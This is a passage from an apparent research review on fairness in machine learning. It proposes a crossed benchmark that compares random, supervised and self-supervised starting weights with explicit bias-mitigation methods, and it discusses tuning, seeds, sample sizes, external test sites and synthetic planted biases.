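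Combining pre-training with an explicit method has stronger support. FairTFM provides the cleanest evidence because its plain and fair versions differed only in the fairness components, and adjusting a single setting traded accuracy for smaller gaps. On photographs, targets for each group narrowed the gaps far more than plain self-supervised training did. The failures suggest two conditions for success. The fairness term must act on the representation the final classifier uses, which it did not when Nicollier and colleagues discarded the projection head. Each group must also have enough examples for the method to learn what to hide or balance.

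Most combined methods need to know each person's group during training, and hospitals and companies often lack that information. Plain pre-training has the practical advantage of not needing it, although developers still need some group data to measure the gaps between groups. Just Train Twice needs little more group data than that, but none of these studies compared it with a pre-trained model.

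Fine-tuning is the main uncertainty in combining unsupervised pre-training with an explicit fairness method. Jin and colleagues got better results from applying a fairness method during fine-tuning than before it, so a developer who plans to change the encoder's weights has good reason to use the method at that stage too.

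## A benchmark that would settle the question

Most existing comparisons change several things at once, such as the network, the training data and the fairness method. Yfantidou and colleagues called for a comparison with models built to reduce bias. A crossed design would provide one by combining every starting point with every fairness method, so researchers could measure what each contributes alone and together.

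### The crossed design

The researchers would train the same network from three starting points:

- random weights
- weights from supervised pre-training, in which the network learns from a large set of records and their labels
- weights from self-supervised pre-training on the same records without the labels.

Researchers would then train each of the three versions on the same smaller labelled set, either with no fairness method or with one of five: reweighing, adversarial debiasing, group DRO, Just Train Twice or last-layer fairness fine-tuning. This gives 18 combinations.

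Supervised pre-training is the control. A self-supervised model learns from more records than one that starts from random weights, so any advantage could come from the extra records. The two pre-trained versions learn from the same records, so comparing them isolates the effect of leaving out the labels. MIMIC would suit this design because researchers could pre-train one version without the labels that show which patients died.

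| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Self-supervised or random weights, no fairness method | Does pre-training narrow the gap? |
| Self-supervised or supervised pre-training, no fairness method | Does leaving out the labels make a difference? |
| Self-supervised weights alone, or random weights with a fairness method | Can pre-training replace that method? |
| Self-supervised or random weights, both with the same fairness method | Does pre-training add to that method? |
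| Self-supervised weights with or without a fairness method | Does a pre-trained model still need the method? |

Suppose the gap is 20 points with random weights, 8 with random weights and reweighing, and 14 with self-supervised weights alone. Pre-training then narrows the gap, but by too little to replace reweighing. If combining self-supervised weights with reweighing leaves a gap of 2 points, pre-training adds its full 6-point benefit to that of reweighing. If the gap stays at 8 points, pre-training adds nothing. The second result would fit the 2024 analogy better, because pre-training can't add to reweighing if both remove the same signal.

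*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) already carries out part of this design. It compares 20 training methods on 12 datasets and, for a few of the methods, also varies the starting weights. The table gives its results for detecting disease in CheXpert X-rays. DINO and Barlow Twins, like SimCLR, are self-supervised methods. Last-layer retraining fits a new final layer to data balanced across groups.

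| Starting weights | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 59.2% | 61.7% | 72.2% |
| SimCLR | 47.9% | 72.3% | 74.8% |
| DINO | 43.0% | 71.5% | 72.8% |
| Barlow Twins | 46.2% | 66.0% | 74.7% |

(Figures are accuracy in the worst-served group.)

Supervised weights were at least 11 points better than any self-supervised weights with ordinary training, but they were the worst with either fairness method. Testing only ordinary training would have missed this reversal. It did not occur on Waterbirds, where supervised weights did best with all three training methods. All the weights were pre-trained on ImageNet photographs, no model started from random weights, and the results include no measure of variation between runs.

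### Last-layer fairness fine-tuning

In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) developed a method that fits naturally with pre-training. They train a network in the ordinary way and freeze everything except the last layer. They then train a new last layer on a dataset sampled to have equal numbers of people in each combination of group and label, with a penalty for the gap between groups.

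The method addresses a problem with penalising a whole network, which can learn to treat the groups equally in its training data but not for new people. Mao and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA and measured the equalized odds gap between men and women, averaged over 20 runs.

| Training | Gap in training data | Gap in test data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network with penalty | 0.0 | 49.9 | 91.4% |
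| New last layer only | 30.8 | 32.7 | 91.3% |
| New last layer, balanced data | 10.0 | 20.7 | 90.8% |
| New last layer, penalty | 17.7 | 15.3 | 90.1% |
| New last layer, balanced data and penalty | 3.1 | 10.7 | 89.2% |

(Gaps are in percentage points and use the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates.)

The method also worked when the encoder was trained only on ImageNet. Balancing and the penalty together cut the gap from 41.2 points to 6.2, while accuracy fell from 87.1% to 84.1%. Both encoders were trained on labels, so the study does not show how well the method works on a self-supervised encoder.

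Retraining the last layer also helps show where a benefit comes from. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary training reached 68.8% accuracy in the worst-served group on Waterbirds, while group DRO reached 90.6%. After they retrained both models' last layers on balanced data, ordinary training reached 91.1% and group DRO 90.0%. The two encoders were about equally good, and group DRO had mainly improved how the last layer used their features. The benchmark should therefore measure each model both as trained and with a retrained last layer. If pre-training improves the encoder itself, its advantage should remain after retraining.

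Izmailov and colleagues also compared models starting from random weights, supervised weights and three kinds of self-supervised weights, using ordinary training and last-layer retraining for each. Supervised weights did best overall, with the self-supervised ones close behind. Random weights did much worse on birds and satellite images, but the gap was smaller on CelebA.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that retraining the last layer works better with held-out data than with data the network has already trained on. A fair comparison would give the other methods access to the held-out data too.

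### Equal tuning budgets

Every combination should get the same number of attempts to find good settings. Otherwise, a method may look fairer only because its developers tuned it more carefully than the baseline.

In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared ordinary training with 13 other methods on seven image datasets, allowing 100 to 200 searches for each method on each dataset. Most of the fairness methods did not reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training. On one dataset, changing only the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, widened the accuracy gap between men and women from 4.2 to 6.8 points.

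Tan and colleagues also compared random weights with ImageNet weights, but only for ordinary training. The ImageNet weights raised accuracy, especially on small datasets, and had mixed effects on the gaps. Since those weights came from labelled pre-training, the result does not show what self-supervised weights would do. The researchers then used ImageNet weights for all the methods, so they could not test whether a fairness method works better with some initial weights than with others.

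Fewer training runs may be enough. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tried 16 random settings for each method, then ran the best one with three seeds. At that rate, the 18 combinations would take 342 training runs per dataset, not counting pre-training. Trying different choices of which layers to freeze should count toward the same 16 settings, since only the pre-trained model had that choice in the 2024 study.

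The supervised versions should use the same augmentations as the self-supervised one. Tan and colleagues found that random augmentation, applied without using group membership, improved accuracy for both groups on all seven datasets. If the augmentations differed, a benefit of augmentation could be mistaken for a benefit of training without labels.

The rule for choosing the best settings also matters. Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared several rules with an ideal one that always picked the model with the highest worst-group accuracy in the test data. On six datasets, choosing by overall accuracy gave worst-group accuracy that averaged 15 points below the ideal, and on CheXpert it was 31 points below. Choosing by accuracy on the worst-predicted label, which requires no group data, averaged only 1.8 points below.

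Using worst-group results to choose settings for the models with no fairness method would itself be an explicit intervention, but not using them would give the fairness methods an advantage. The researchers could report both versions. The models chosen by overall accuracy would test implicit mitigation, and those chosen with group data would allow a fair comparison with the explicit methods.

### Matched accuracy

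Gaps between groups often shrink when a model gets worse, so the benchmark should compare models that are about equally accurate. Most explicit methods have a setting that trades accuracy for a smaller gap. Researchers can vary this setting, plot the gap at each level of accuracy, and compare the pre-trained model with the explicit method at the same accuracy.

MCDP, one of the penalty methods that Tan and colleagues tested, reduced the demographic parity gap on CelebA from 32.8 points to 6.9. But overall accuracy fell from 86.6% to 80.3%, and accuracy for the worse-served sex fell from 83.8% to 77.1%. A comparison of gaps alone would rank this model far above an ordinarily trained one.

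### Results for the worst-served group

Two models can have the same overall accuracy and the same gap measure but distribute their errors differently across groups. The benchmark should therefore report results for every group, especially the worst-served one.

Tan and colleagues formalise this as a "no-harm" condition:

error in group g with the new method ≤ error in group g with ordinary training, for every group g.

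A method that improves accuracy for both groups meets the condition. One that improves it for the worse-served group but lowers it for the other is a compromise, and one that lowers it for both is a failure, even if the gap shrinks. In the 2024 study, pre-training narrowed the gap between age groups on MIMIC, but AUC fell by 0.018 for patients under 65 and by 0.002 for older patients, so the result would count as a failure.

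Applied strictly, the condition would also reject a method for a drop of 0.002, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers should decide in advance how large a loss they would tolerate, such as one percentage point, and check whether the data rule out a larger loss.

Researchers should also check the condition on people whose data they did not use to choose the settings. Tan and colleagues found that last-layer retraining met the condition on all seven validation sets but on only two of the seven test sets.

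### Several seeds and enough patients

The same training procedure can produce different gaps when the random seed changes. When Tan and colleagues trained ordinary models to detect malignant skin lesions, the gap between younger and older patients averaged 4.1 points over five runs, with a standard deviation of 2.1. If another method varied as much, five runs of each could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 3 points. None of the 13 methods changed the average gap by that much. Twenty runs of each would lower that threshold to about 1.3 points.

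Researchers should repeat both pre-training and fine-tuning with different seeds. If all the fine-tuned models share one encoder, their results may agree closely even when that encoder is unusually good or bad.

More seeds cannot make up for too few patients. Suppose a test set includes 400 Black patients, and 9.2% of them die, as in MIMIC. That gives about 37 deaths. If the model misses 11 of them, its miss rate is 30%, with a standard error of

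√(0.30 × 0.70 / 37) = 0.075.

The 95% confidence interval extends about 15 points on each side, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 45%. Reducing the uncertainty to 5 points either way would require data on about 320 deaths, or 3,500 patients. Even with that many patients in each of two groups, the gap between their miss rates would be uncertain by about 7 points either way.

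Testing both models on the same patients reduces the uncertainty in the difference between them. Suppose a second model misses 8 of the 37 deaths, which makes its miss rate 8 points lower than the first model's. If the models were tested on separate patients, that difference would be uncertain by about 20 points either way. If they were tested on the same patients, and both missed the same 6 deaths while the first alone missed 5 others and the second alone missed 2, the uncertainty would fall to about 14 points, which is still too much to tell which model is better.

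With 18 combinations and several groups, some differences will also look significant by chance. The researchers should choose their main comparisons before seeing the results, and could start with the five in the first table.

### Test data from other sites

A smaller gap at one hospital may not carry over to another, as the CheXzero comparison showed. Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, point out that nobody knows whether fairness methods that work in one evaluation also work for populations it did not include. Tan and colleagues' benchmark cannot answer this question because its test sets came from the same collections as its training data.

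Researchers should choose all the benchmark's settings at one hospital and test the finished models at several others. Chest X-rays would be a practical choice, because MIMIC and CheXpert come from different hospitals but cover the same protected attributes. The researchers should repeat the accuracy matching at each hospital.

Researchers could then fine-tune the models on a small set of labels from each new hospital and test them again. The first test would show whether a fairness benefit transfers unchanged, and the second would show whether a hospital could restore a lost benefit with local data.

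### Planting a known bias

Real records contain many sources of bias, so even a well-run comparison may not show which one pre-training has removed. Stanley and colleagues avoided this problem by creating data with a bias they designed.

The researchers made 2,002 synthetic brain scans by deforming a standard brain image. One small deformation, in the left insular cortex, represented disease. A second marked membership of an invented group and appeared in 70% of the scans with disease and 30% of those without, so a network could use it as a shortcut to the diagnosis. They made three versions of each simulated patient, with the marker near the disease region, far from it or absent. If the gap between groups was larger in either of the first two versions than in the third, the difference had to come from the marker.

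They then trained the same network on each version with five seeds and compared three ways to reduce the bias: reweighing, training a separate model for each group, and unlearning. Unlearning, a relative of adversarial debiasing, trains the encoder until a classifier can no longer identify the group.

| Gap added by the marker | True-positive rate, near | False-positive rate, near | True-positive rate, far | False-positive rate, far |
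|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 22.1 | 20.3 | 17.4 | 11.9 |
| Reweighing | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Unlearning | 12.2 | 15.5 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Separate models | −2.3 | −1.5 | −3.1 | −1.5 |

(Gaps are in percentage points, relative to the same method on scans without the marker.)

Reweighing removed almost all of the added gap. Unlearning left much of it, even though the network could no longer predict the group better than chance. The figures for separate models are misleading because those models already had a gap of 22.9 points in true-positive rates on scans with no marker. Each model was trained on a group with a different share of disease.

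The study also shows a problem with the no-harm condition. With the marker near the disease region, reweighing lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 84.7% in the group with the marker and from 87.2% to 84.0% in the other group. Under Tan and colleagues' rule, reweighing would count as a failure even though it worked. But the test scans had the same link between marker and disease as the training scans, so the shortcut still helped the ordinary model. Overall accuracy after reweighing was 84.3%, close to the 84.8% that ordinary training achieved on scans without the marker. A benchmark that plants a shortcut should therefore measure accuracy and harm on test data where the shortcut no longer works.

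Stanley and colleagues did not include a self-supervised model, but researchers could add one to the benchmark. The theory of contrastive learning predicts that the encoder is less likely to keep the marker if augmentation regularly alters it. If the gap then moved as predicted, pre-training would have passed both the mechanism test and the control test, at least for this kind of bias. Stanley and colleagues caution that their simulated groups do not represent real populations, so the result would still need checking on patients' records.

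The 2024 claim is mainly about biased labels, so the benchmark should include those too. The researchers could mark a growing share of one group's positive cases as negative, as Ceccon and colleagues did, and keep the correct labels for testing. They should run this experiment twice. If they corrupt only the labels used in supervised pre-training, the self-supervised encoder should have the advantage. If they also corrupt the fine-tuning labels, as would usually happen in practice, they could measure how much of that advantage remains in the finished model.
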